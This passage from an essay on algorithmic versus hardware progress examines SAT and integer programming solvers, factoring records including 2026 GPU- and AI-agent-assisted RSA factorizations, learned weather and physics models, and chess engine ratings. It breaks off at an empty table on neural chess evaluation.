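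Yu and colleagues produced all these figures themselves, and SATLUTION doesn't appear in the official ranking. They ran the human-written solvers and their own on the same machines, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. Their machines were evidently faster than the organisers', as the same two human entries had solved only 327 and 321 problems in the competition. An independent run would also settle whether the answers are correct. Under the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* for 2026, every solver in the main track must supply a certificate for each answer that a separate program can check. SATLUTION used such checks during development, but its own developers ran them.

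Even if the result holds up, it fits the familiar pattern, because the agents began with decades of human work and improved it through many small changes. Testing each round also took a lot of computation, so better hardware helped produce the better algorithm.

### How fast was mixed integer programming improving?

A mixed integer programming solver begins by ignoring the rule that some quantities must be whole numbers, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If the answer calls for 2.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most two trucks and another with at least three. It solves each case in the same way and discards any that can't lead to a better plan than the best one found so far. This method, called branch and bound, can create millions of cases. Most algorithmic improvements reduce their number, for example by adding constraints that rule out fractional answers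 or by finding a good plan early.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* recounts that Andrea Lodi reported an average speedup of 67.9 times, or a doubling every 2.6 years, from a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX that Bixby tested. At Grace's rate of one doubling a year, the speedup would have been about 65,000 times.

The treatment of unsolved problems probably explains much of this gap. On the same hardware, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem, the 1991 version solved 15 percent of the 1,852 problems and the 2007 version solved 67 percent. Lodi's average covers 1,734 problems, although the old version had solved fewer than 300. He must have assigned a time to the others, presumably the limit, even where the old version would have needed years, so his 67.9 is a minimum. Bixby charted the speedup from each version to the next. Multiplying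 these speedups gives the same answer as a direct comparison only if every step uses the same problems and treats failures the same way, so the two calculations must have differed in at least one of these respects.

Some estimates are larger than Grace's. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, excluding hardware improvements, which is a doubling about every 15 months. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reprints a chart from Bixby that covers the history of CPLEX and Gurobi up to 2019. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bixby designed the benchmark and did the analysis while running Gurobi's company, and so had an incentive to show a lot of progress. It adds that the time limit in his tests probably made the older solvers look faster than they were, which would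 make his estimate too low.

Thorsten Koch of the Zuse Institute in Berlin and three colleagues collected several earlier comparisons in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* and added their own. The table gives the average speedup from software in each comparison and the doubling time it implies.

| Solvers compared | Problems | Speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
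| CPLEX, 1991 and 2007 | 1,734 | 67.9 | 2.6 years |
| CPLEX, 1997 and 2002 | 758 | 12 | 1.4 years |
| CPLEX, 2002 and 2012 | 2,928 | 4.7 | 4.5 years |
| Best available, about 2001 and 2020 | 105 | 50 | 3.5 years |

Progress seems to have been fastest around the turn of the century and slower since. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the rows differ in which problems they use and how many of them the older solver could finish. In the test of CPLEX from 2002 to 2012, the old version ran out of time on 732 problems and the new one on 87. Speedups were also much larger than average on hard problems. Between 1997 and 2002, CPLEX became 12 times faster overall, but 528 times faster on problems that had originally taken more than 27 hours.

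### Two decades of solvers on one machine

Koch and colleagues ran solvers from about 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern desktop computer. The fastest solver varied greatly from problem to problem, so for each problem they used the best time achieved by any solver from each period. On problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, algorithms had become about 50 times faster for mixed integer programming and about nine times faster for linear programming.

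To measure hardware, they ran CPLEX code from 2000 on a Pentium III and on the modern computer. The modern computer was about 20 times faster on average, but the difference varied widely between problems. Combined with the algorithmic gains, this gives a total speedup of about 1,000 times for mixed integer programming and 180 times for linear programming.

The 50-fold gain for mixed integer programming equals 5.6 doublings, the ninefold gain for linear programming 3.2, and the 20-fold gain for hardware 4.3. Algorithms therefore gained about 130 percent as much as hardware for mixed integer programming and about 73 percent as much for linear programming. The linear programming figure falls within Grace's range, and the mixed integer programming figure lies above it, as her own did. Algorithms improved much more slowly than a doubling a year, but so did hardware. Its 20-fold improvement over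 about 20 years is a doubling every 4.6 years, whereas a doubling every two years would have given a factor of 1,000.

Hardware's slower pace may also explain why SAT algorithms matched hardware in the experiment with the 1999 machine, even though at Grace's rates they should have fallen well behind. Solvers rely heavily on fast access to memory, and the old code that Koch and colleagues timed ran on a single core, so its speed grew much less over twenty years of new chips than the number of transistors did. If hardware doubles a SAT solver's speed every 4.6 years, algorithms that reduce solving time by 10 percent a year gain about 70 percent as much as hardware, and those that reduce it by 19 percent a year gain about 40 percent more than hardware.

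The 50-fold figure is inflated because Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight cores, while the old ones could generally use only one. Calling the gain algorithmic is defensible, since programmers had to redesign their algorithms to use several cores, but the new solvers could also use more computation. Developers had also tuned the newer solvers to the public library the test problems came from.

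Koch and colleagues think their figure still considerably understates progress, because it leaves out every problem the old solvers couldn't finish. The library's 2017 benchmark has 240 problems, including 149 that no old solver could finish within a day on the modern computer. The new ones solved these in 104 seconds on average. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a speedup of about 830, but Koch and colleagues reject this calculation because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken.

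They show that such a calculation can easily produce almost any speedup, depending on how failures are counted. With the same solvers and problems from the 2017 benchmark, counting each failure as the full time limit gives an average speedup of 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as a hundred times the 24-hour limit raises it to 8,125-fold. They therefore report the 50-fold speedup separately from the number of newly solvable problems.

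A single rate is also misleading because progress on a typical hard problem changes over time. At first no solver can finish it. Then a better algorithm does, and for some years both algorithms and hardware reduce the time. Once the problem is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware. On one test problem, the old solver examined 28,354 cases and took more than 32 hours on the Pentium III, while the new one examined a single case and took under three seconds on the modern machine. On another, the new solver still needed 192,719 cases, and the combined gain from software and hardware was only 57-fold.

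In linear programming, solvers improved mainly through better engineering, as the theory had hardly advanced. Given enough time and memory, the old solvers could still solve nearly every problem the new ones could, except the very largest. One such problem, with about 29 million variables, became public in 2008, when no program could solve it. A year later, CPLEX solved it in 139 days. More recent software solved it in 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores.

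### Graphics processors and new solvers

In 2020, as far as Koch and colleagues knew, no leading solver used graphics processors, the chips that had made deep learning practical. These chips are best at arithmetic on tables of mostly nonzero numbers. In a typical planning problem, each constraint involves only a few of the variables, so the tables representing the problem are almost all zeros, and solvers save time by skipping the zeros.

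That has begun to change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports continued progress, with solvers using graphics processors more effectively for linear programs. Mixed integer solvers could also benefit, because they solve linear programs at every step of the search. Such gains would be hard to attribute to algorithms or hardware alone, because they require both a new chip and a method suited to it.

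Competition has also increased. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists several solvers that Chinese companies have released since 2019, including COPT from Cardinal Operations, MindOpt from Alibaba and OptVerse from Huawei. Some now rank among the best in mathematician Hans Mittelmann's public benchmarks.

Koch and colleagues expected diminishing returns because each new idea helped with a smaller share of problems than the last, though they still found significant improvements in every release. More computing power alone wouldn't help much either. Giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of two would have solved only 14 more of the test problems. There is no comparable measurement yet of what graphics processors add, so it is too early to say whether they have brought back the pace of the 1990s.

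## Did factoring and physics simulation keep their pace?

Factoring records fell well behind Grace's trend of 5.5 digits a year, which would have put the record at 324 digits by September 2026. It stood at 270, mostly because people stopped increasing the computation they used, though nobody found a fundamentally better method either. Physics simulation is harder to judge because the early figures can't be extended. The clearest later advance is in weather forecasting, where neural networks now beat conventional models on most scores and need far less computation per forecast.

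### How to factor a large number

A computer multiplies two 116-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second. Recovering them from their 232-digit product took about 2,000 years of processor time, according to *Primes in geometric series and finite permutation groups* (2020). The RSA encryption scheme of 1977 relies on this difference, because the product is public but reading the messages requires the primes. In 1991 the company behind the scheme published a list of such products as a challenge, with cash prizes, and most later factoring records are for numbers on that list. Cook warns in *New RSA number factored* that their names are confusing, because some give the number's length in decimal digits and others in bits. For example, RSA-768, with 768 bits, is smaller than RSA-260, with 260 digits.

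Dividing by one prime after another is hopeless, since there are more than 10¹¹³ primes with up to 116 digits. Modern methods instead look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target. Take 1,649 as an example:

- 41² leaves a remainder of 32, and 43² leaves 200.
- Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80².
- 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
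- Therefore 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194.
- The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

The remainders 32 and 200 were useful because their only prime factors are 2 and 5. Mathematicians call numbers with only small prime factors smooth. With enough smooth numbers, one can always find some whose product contains every prime an even number of times, which makes it a square. Large numbers are rarely smooth, so most of the computing time goes into searching for smooth ones.

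The number field sieve, the best method known for large general numbers, makes this search easier by keeping the candidates small. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) describes its use on RSA-240. The team first chose two polynomials suited to the target, which took 76 of roughly 1,000 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Each pair of whole numbers yields two candidates, one from each polynomial, and the program keeps the pairs for which both are smooth. This search takes most of the time. The program then arranges the surviving pairs in an enormous matrix, mostly zeros, and solves it to find a combination that produces two squares. Extracting the primes from the squares takes little computing time.

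For a number *N*, the running time grows approximately as

exp((64/9)^(1/3) × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

The full formula also multiplies the exponent by a factor that approaches 1 as *N* grows. Nobody knows this factor precisely at practical sizes, so the formula predicts absolute times poorly, but it works better for comparing numbers of similar size. By the formula, RSA-250 should take 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240. According to the announcement quoted in *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020), the RSA-250 computation took about 2,700 core-years on the same reference processor, which is also 2.7 times as much as RSA-240 took.

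Comparing the number field sieve with the older quadratic sieve shows how much a better algorithm helps. The number field sieve factored a 155-digit number in 1999, and the quadratic sieve factored the same number only in 2026, with the help of graphics processors. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) lists the time a modern version of the quadratic sieve needs on recent processors, which rises from about one core-hour for 100 digits to 11,664 core-hours for 150, or six to seven times more work for every ten extra digits.

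### Grace's trend

Grace gives the factoring trend of 5.5 digits a year twice, with different dates. Her summary applies it to the last two decades, while the body of the survey applies it to the rise from about twenty digits in the 1970s to 222 digits. The longer period fits the rate better, because gaining 202 digits at 5.5 a year takes about 37 years. Growth was faster in the later part of that period. About 600 volunteers finished factoring a 129-digit number in April 1994, and the record reached 232 digits in December 2009, a rise of 6.6 digits a year.

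The figure of 222 digits appears to be a mistake. The record when Grace wrote was RSA-768, a 768-bit number with 232 digits. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) dates that factorization to December 2009. Correcting the figure raises her long-run rate only to about 5.8 digits a year.

Grace's figure of ten-thousandfold growth in the computing time behind the records starts from 1990. Her units changed in 2000, from years on a machine performing a million instructions per second to years on a one-gigahertz processor, and she converted between them with a round number. Both units measure computation rather than calendar time, so the increase includes faster machines as well as more of them. Ten-thousandfold growth in about twenty years is a doubling every 18 months, close to Moore's law, so Grace suspected that the records roughly reflected what people could factor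 in a fixed amount of calendar time, but she still could not split the gain between hardware and algorithms.

### What happened after 2009

Richard Brent, an Australian mathematician, had published a different extrapolation in 2000. In the formula for the number field sieve, the logarithm of the running time grows roughly as the cube root of the number of digits. Under Moore's law, the logarithm of computing power grows in a straight line. The cube root of the record should then also grow in a straight line, and Brent fitted one to past records. With *D* for digits and *Y* for the year, his formula is

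*D*^(1/3) = (*Y* − 1928.6) / 13.24.

It gives 232 digits for the end of 2009, which was exactly right, and 309 digits, the length of a 1,024-bit key, for 2018. *Architecture of a Quantum Multicomputer Optimized for Shor's Factoring Algorithm*, written in 2006, cites the same two dates and describes progress as on track.

The table sets the later records beside both extrapolations, with Grace's rate applied from December 2009.

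| Number | Date | Digits | At 5.5 digits a year | Brent's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | December 2009 | 232 | 232 | 232 |
| RSA-240 | December 2019 | 240 | 287 | 328 |
| RSA-250 | February 2020 | 250 | 288 | 331 |
| RSA-260 | September 2026 | 260 | 324 | 407 |
| RSA-896 | September 2026 | 270 | 324 | 407 |

The factoring record rose by only eight digits in the first ten years. Over the whole period it rose by 2.3 digits a year, about 40 percent of Grace's rate. Brent's formula was much less accurate than Grace's rate after 2009, because it has the cube root of the number of digits rising in a straight line, so the number of digits grows faster and faster. It predicted a 270-digit record in early 2014.

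These records are for general numbers. A faster variant of the sieve works on numbers of a special form, such as 2¹⁰⁶¹ − 1, and LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists a 320-digit number of this form from 2012. Combining the two sets of records would make progress look much faster than it was.

### Less computation or slower algorithms?

The number of core-years behind each factoring record leveled off. RSA-768 took about 2,000, RSA-240 about 1,000 and RSA-250 about 2,700. Cores had improved, so the total computation still grew, but far more slowly than the hundredfold per decade seen between 1990 and 2009.

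According to a rough estimate from the running-time formula, the record would have reached about 280 digits by 2019 if computation had grown another hundredfold since 2009, even with no algorithmic progress. Grace's trend gives 287, so the missing computation is enough to explain nearly the whole shortfall. One likely reason the computation was missing is that the RSA challenge, which offered prizes, ended in 2007. Another is that people could no longer learn much about security from a new record, since 768-bit keys were already broken and the recommended ones were much longer.

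Factoring algorithms improved in this period, but within the same basic method. *Smooth Subsum Search* (2023) reports little progress in new techniques for practical factoring. It introduces a way to find smooth numbers five to seven times faster than the quadratic sieve when factoring numbers of 30 to 100 digits, which are far below record size. The gains at record size came from engineering. Boudot and colleagues built a simulator to choose the many interacting settings of the number field sieve and used a faster way of testing large batches of candidates for smoothness. Specialists had known some of these ideas for years but had not applied them to a general factoring record.

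The closest thing to a measurement on fixed hardware comes from the discrete logarithm, a related problem that the number field sieve also solves. Boudot and colleagues collected the data for a 795-bit case in 25 percent less time than an earlier team had reported in 2016 for a 768-bit case, on similar hardware. By the formula, the larger case should take about 2.25 times as much work, so the software had become roughly three times as fast in three and a half years. That is a doubling every 2.2 years, about as fast as Moore's law. The comparison covers one stage of one computation, and the formula is only approximate, but the result doesn't suggest that algorithmic progress had stopped.

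At this size, though, a threefold speedup adds only about eleven digits to the numbers that can be factored. Factoring therefore looks stagnant when progress is measured in digits, even though its speedup looks ordinary among the fields in Grace's survey.

### Graphics processors and AI agents

Two records fell within weeks of each other in 2026, after a gap of more than six years. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) credits Eric Lu of Cognition, a start-up that makes the AI programming agent Devin, with factoring RSA-260 on 3 September. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he would expect RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much work as RSA-250, which made it feasible but "not exactly low-hanging fruit".

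Lu used the same number field sieve and open-source program that had factored RSA-250, according to his technical account, summarised in Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). He moved the demanding parts to graphics processors, and Devin agents helped write and tune the code. The job used about 4,900 processor-days, 78 percent of them on the search for smooth numbers, and Lu valued the computing at about $414,000. The search produced 8.3 billion distinct relations, the useful pairs from which the program built a matrix with 656 million rows. Lu estimates that he made the search about ten times cheaper than the best previously published method.

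Stephen Weis, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored RSA-896 the same month. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped him adapt the same program to graphics processors. The computation took ten days and used up to 2,048 processors at once, for a total of about 30 processor-years. Weis stressed that he had not significantly sped up the factoring algorithm itself.

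As with linear programming on graphics processors, neither record can be credited to hardware or algorithms alone, because the sieve couldn't use the chips well until someone had rewritten it. The AI agents made that rewriting easier, but they didn't change how the work grows with the size of the number. By the formula, a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, an amount within reach of a large data centre. A 2,048-bit key, a common size today, would take tens of billions of times as much.

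In November 2026, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* reported that AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with university researchers, had found a better way to factor many keys of the same length together. The method cuts the average work for each further 1,024-bit key about thirtyfold compared with earlier techniques. Sharing work across keys doesn't help an attacker with only one target, so the result isn't a thirtyfold advance on the factoring record.

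Later that month, Google published a proof, by another of its AI systems, about guaranteed running times. The number field sieve's formula rests on unproved assumptions, and the best fully proved bound dated from 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that the new bound has the cube root of ln *N* in its exponent, where the old one had the square root. If the proof is correct, this is a theoretical advance. But the new exponent has a constant factor of 105, where the old one had 1, so if smaller terms are ignored, the new bound is better only for numbers with more than ten trillion digits.

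Rumours then spread that an AI company had secretly found a fast way to factor. According to *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the rumours were still unconfirmed in early December, and the Anthropic paper that some people had expected to contain the breakthrough wasn't about RSA.

### Simulating fusion and magnets

The early evidence on physics is much thinner. Both of Grace's examples come from the energy department's 2004 report, which argued for funding. The fusion chart plots effective speed, the speed a computer would need to match the new program using the old methods. Hardware appears as a straight line, and other lines seem to represent improvements in different applications. Grace read the chart as showing exponential growth, with better methods and better hardware contributing about equally.

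Algorithms had a much larger share of the progress in the other example, simulations of magnetic materials. According to the report, hardware contributed three orders of magnitude over 25 years and algorithms contributed seven. That is a doubling every two and a half years for hardware and every thirteen months for algorithms. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms gained more than twice as much as hardware, well above Grace's headline range and her summary of physics as roughly half and half.

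How these simulations work explains why such a large gain is believable and why it doesn't generalise. The programs represent a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows and sample their possible arrangements at random. Older programs considered one arrow at a time, which is very slow near the temperature at which a material loses its magnetism, because large patches of arrows line up. In the late 1980s physicists found ways to flip whole patches at once. With the old methods, the number of passes needed to get a fresh sample in standard models grows roughly with the square of the grid's width, but with the new ones it hardly grows at all. The gain near that temperature is therefore enormous for a grid a thousand arrows wide and slight for a small one. At other temperatures the old methods work well enough.

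The passage Grace quotes doesn't give the grid size or the temperature, and the fusion chart is no clearer. Without a defined test problem, nobody can continue the series by running newer programs on the same task.

### Neural networks as equation solvers

Since about 2020, many researchers have trained neural networks to replace part or all of a physics simulation. A conventional fluid solver divides space into cells and uses the equations of fluid flow to compute how each cell changes over a short time step. A network can learn from examples to predict the result directly, often over much longer steps. Papers have reported speedups of tens to thousands of times.

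In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim checked claims that machine learning outperforms standard methods. They required that the network and the conventional solver be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and that the conventional solver be efficient for the problem. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard method, 60 (79 percent) used a weak baseline.

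The accuracy condition matters because conventional solvers can gain a lot of speed by giving up a little accuracy. In two dimensions, making the cells four times as wide cuts their number to one sixteenth. It usually also allows time steps four times as long, so the solver does one sixty-fourth of the work. A network that runs 50 times faster than the fine-grid solver, but is only as accurate as the coarse-grid one, is then slower than a conventional solver of equal accuracy. Learned solvers may still be useful, but McGreivy and Hakim's count means that published speedups can't simply be added to Grace's record of algorithmic progress.

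### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a stronger case, because the baseline is one of the best forecasting models, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has spent decades improving and uses every day. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, which describes a network called GraphCast. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this with its own predictions as input until it reaches ten days. GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's main model on 90 percent of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length tested. It produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip, while the conventional model needs a supercomputer.

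A single forecast can score well partly by being vague. Networks trained to minimise average error blur storms whose position is uncertain, because a sharp storm in the wrong place adds more error than a smooth average. Forecasters therefore also run ensembles, sets of forecasts meant to cover the range of likely outcomes. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), Ilan Price and colleagues tested GenCast, a DeepMind network built to produce ensembles, against ECMWF's ensemble. GenCast did better on 97 percent of 1,320 measures.

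ECMWF put a learned model, the AIFS, into operation alongside its conventional one on 25 February 2025, and added an ensemble version on 1 July. It reported that the AIFS improved forecasts by up to 20 percent on some measures and cut the energy needed to make one by a factor of about 1,000. This counts as algorithmic progress in the survey's terms, and few of the survey's examples are as large.

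The thousandfold saving applies only to running the forecast, however. It leaves out the considerable computation needed to train the network and to produce its training data, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with a conventional physics model. The AIFS also starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that the conventional system produces. Its grid is coarser too, with points roughly 30 kilometres apart instead of 9, so the saving is not for an identical forecast.

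Average scores also don't show how well a model forecasts the rarest weather. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GraphCast and other leading networks on heat, cold and wind more extreme than any in their training data. ECMWF's conventional model was more accurate at nearly all forecast lengths. The networks tended to predict too few records and to make them too mild, and their temperature errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by more.

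## Did chess programs keep gaining fifty points a year?

The chess program Stockfish gained about 47 Elo points a year from 2013 to 2021 on a rating list that holds hardware constant. That is close to the fifty points a year in Grace's survey, but the survey's figure included the benefit of faster computers. Since 2021 the best programs have gained only about ten points a year on a similar list. Part of the slowdown comes from the Elo scale, which compresses the differences between programs that draw most of their games.

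### How an engine chooses a move

Chess programs, usually called engines, pick their moves by searching a tree of possible continuations. In the classical design that Regan describes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the engine tries its legal moves, then the opponent's replies, and so on to some depth. At the end of each line, a formula written by programmers scores the position. A pawn counts for 100, a knight or bishop for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. The engine then works back up the tree, assuming each side picks its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

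A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so a full search multiplies the work by that much at every level. Engines avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning. For example, if one move guarantees a score of 3 and the engine finds an opponent's reply that holds another move to 2, it can drop the second move without searching the remaining replies. If the engine examines good moves first, the work grows only about sixfold per level, in line with the estimate Grace cites.

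Later engines save more work by searching unpromising moves less deeply and by checking whether a position is so good that they could skip a turn and still be ahead. These shortcuts can make an engine miss a strong move, but Regan reports that they bring the growth in work per level below a factor of two. Ten extra levels take about a thousand times as much work at a factor of two, compared with 60 million times as much at a factor of six.

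### What the rating lists recorded

Grace's figure of fifty points a year comes mainly from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays engines against each other at tournament speed. The rating of the top engine at the end of each year rose fairly smoothly at that rate from 1985 to 2007. L. Stephen Coles had earlier estimated a gain of about forty points a year since 1960.

The top rating on SSDF's list jumped in 2008. In the same update, SSDF moved some of its programs from a 1.2 GHz processor to a 2.4 GHz one with four cores, and Deep Rybka 3 overtook the previous leader, Rybka 2.3.1. Two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, also recorded a large jump when Rybka 3 arrived, although they hadn't changed their hardware. Grace found that SSDF's jump exceeded theirs by roughly 120 points, which is how much the average program on SSDF's list gained at the hardware switch. So the new engine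 and the new hardware each produced a large gain.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the 2008 jump equaled four years of ordinary progress, and that no jump between 1984 and 2018 equaled ten years or more.

Grace found almost no progress in the five years after the jump, but the rating lists were a poor basis for judging it. SSDF's top rating fell as often as it rose, even though the best available program shouldn't get worse when old programs remain available. All of CEGT's top engines lost about 200 points at once in early 2012, presumably because the testers changed their method. Graham Banks of CCRL told Grace that late jumps in its ratings probably also came from experiments with the rating method.

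In 2013 CCRL, which compares engines on equal hardware, rated Komodo 256 points above Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006. That is a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone, although nearly all of it came in a single jump.

### How much of the gain was hardware?

Grace estimated from CCRL's ratings of different Rybka versions that doubling the number of processors added 30 to 60 points. If the same holds for hardware in general, and hardware doubled every 18 months, hardware accounted for 20 to 40 of the 50 points a year. The table gives the split for several values of the gain per doubling.

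| Points per doubling | Hardware, points a year | Algorithms, points a year | Algorithmic gain relative to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 30 | 150% |
| 45 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 80 | 53 | −3 | None |

Grace's "approximately half" fits these numbers, but they would also fit if hardware had produced four fifths of the improvement. Her other evidence doesn't narrow the range. When she subtracted the likely effects of extra cores and 64-bit software from SSDF's 120-point gain, only 0 to 30 points remained for doubling the processor's speed, whereas chess forums put the effect of a doubling at 60 points.

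The 80 in the last row comes from Bob Hyatt, the programmer of the engine Crafty. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) discusses a forum post in which Hyatt compared his 2010 version with the one from 1995 on the same hardware. The newer version was 360 points stronger, a gain of 24 points a year. He also credited a thousandfold increase in computer speed with about 800 points, at 80 per doubling. Together these gains come to 77 points a year, well above the trend on any list. Hyatt thought the totals were too high but expected the ratio between them to hold, with Crafty's algorithmic gain about 45 percent as large as its hardware gain.

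The value of doubling computation also depends on the starting amount. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, played Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with a hand-written evaluation, against a copy of itself with half the thinking time. He repeated this down to very short times, for twelve halvings in all. The table groups his results in fours.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
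|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 |

The individual steps are noisy, and matches between copies of one engine tend to exaggerate rating differences. The shape of the curve also depends on the engine. Hippke notes that a doubling stopped adding 70 points at around 1 million positions per move for Stockfish 8, but only above 4 million for Houdini 3. Still, a doubling clearly added much more to a slow machine's rating than to a fast one's, so no single figure can be used to divide several decades of progress between hardware and software.

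SSDF's later ratings are consistent with this. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) includes three engines that were tested on both the four-core machine from 2008 and a newer one with eight cores and a 50 percent higher clock speed. They gained 37, 77 and 19 points, an average of 44, with at least three times the computation. The margins of error are nearly as large as the gains, but all three gains are well below the 120 points from the 2008 upgrade.

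Specialists had trouble predicting these diminishing returns long before that. Regan recounts that in 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded that deeper search alone would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. That same year, the team behind the chess machine Deep Thought projected that searching 14 or 15 levels would give a rating of 3400. The strength of its successor, Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fell between the two forecasts.

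### An old engine against a new one

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to avoid points altogether and measure progress in computation. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would distinguish two kinds of software gain. A new engine may be better at any amount of computation, or it may only be better suited to the large amounts that programmers now have. He proposed two matches:

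1. Run the old engine on the hardware of its day, and find how little computation the new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on modern hardware, and find how much computation the old engine needs to beat it.

The first match measures how much better software has become at the old engine's own task. The second also includes the gain from adapting to bigger computers. Christiano suggested using Fritz, the engine that won the 1995 world computer championship, as the old engine. He also wanted to leave out knowledge that took more computation to obtain than programmers could have used at the time, such as the contents of a trained neural network.

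Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated that Stockfish could play at Deep Blue's level on a PC from 1994. In 2021 Hippke redid the comparison using Stockfish's measured speed on old machines, and found that it needed a PC from 1997 to match Kasparov. Engines of the time didn't reach that level on ordinary PCs until about 2006, so modern software could match Kasparov on hardware nearly ten years older.

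Using Hippke's graphs, Christiano estimated that Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 championship with about one fiftieth of the computation used by the winner, Fritz. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. In Hippke's benchmarks, Stockfish 8 examines about 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 71 million on a desktop processor from 2021, about 11,500 times as many.

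A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, and a factor of 1,000 is about ten. Measured in doublings, algorithms gained at most 56 percent as much as hardware, and about 42 percent if the hardware factor is 11,500. These figures are around or below the bottom of Grace's headline range.

The conclusion reverses if the target is the strength of 2015 engines, and software looks far more important than hardware. Christiano read the graphs as showing that the old algorithms basically can't be scaled up that far.

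Both readings are correct, because the gain from a better algorithm depends on how well the engine has to play. The speedup at a given rating *R* is

computation the old engine needs to reach *R* / computation the new engine needs to reach *R*.

An old engine's rating rises more and more slowly as it gets more computation, so the computation it needs to match a newer engine grows much faster than the computation the newer engine uses. In a simplified model of the search, if each extra level multiplies the old engine's work by six and the new engine's by two, the new engine's efficiency advantage triples with each level. It is 81 times as efficient at four levels and 59,049 times at ten. The improvement is therefore scale-dependent, meaning that it is larger on bigger computers.

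Christiano needed the lower figure because he wanted to know how far ahead a research group would be if it suddenly had twenty years of extra software progress. In 1995, that progress would have let the group win with a fiftieth of the leader's computation. Someone asking how chess engines became as strong as they are today would use the higher figure.

Hippke also attempted the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He couldn't connect the Fritz of the 1990s to modern testing software, so he used Rebel 6, an engine from the same decade. Rebel lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish on a modern computer, so he couldn't measure the gap between the two engines. From their existing ratings, he expected about one draw in every 2,200 games.

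Hippke then tried a smaller gap, between Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Algorithms therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, making the algorithmic gain 167 percent of the hardware gain. Each game lasted 30 seconds or less, and he only assumed that slower games would give the same result.

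An experiment from 2014 supports the same conclusion. According to Regan, a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times as fast. At that level of play, a decade of software progress therefore added more strength than 5.6 doublings of hardware speed.

### Neural networks arrive

In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. A neural network replaced the hand-written evaluation and also suggested which moves to examine. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a match, but it ran on specialised chips while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage came from the algorithm and how much from the hardware.

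The SSDF list has the same problem. In December 2022 its leader was Lc0, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, with a rating of 3575. Lc0 was 40 points above Stockfish 11, the highest-rated engine on the list with a hand-written evaluation. That lead is within the combined margins of error, and Lc0 used a graphics card.

A cleaner test came in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that runs on an ordinary processor. They kept the classical tree search and used the network to score positions. Other engines did the same, and SSDF tested versions from before and after the change on the same machine.

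| Engine | Hand-written evaluation | Neural evaluation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
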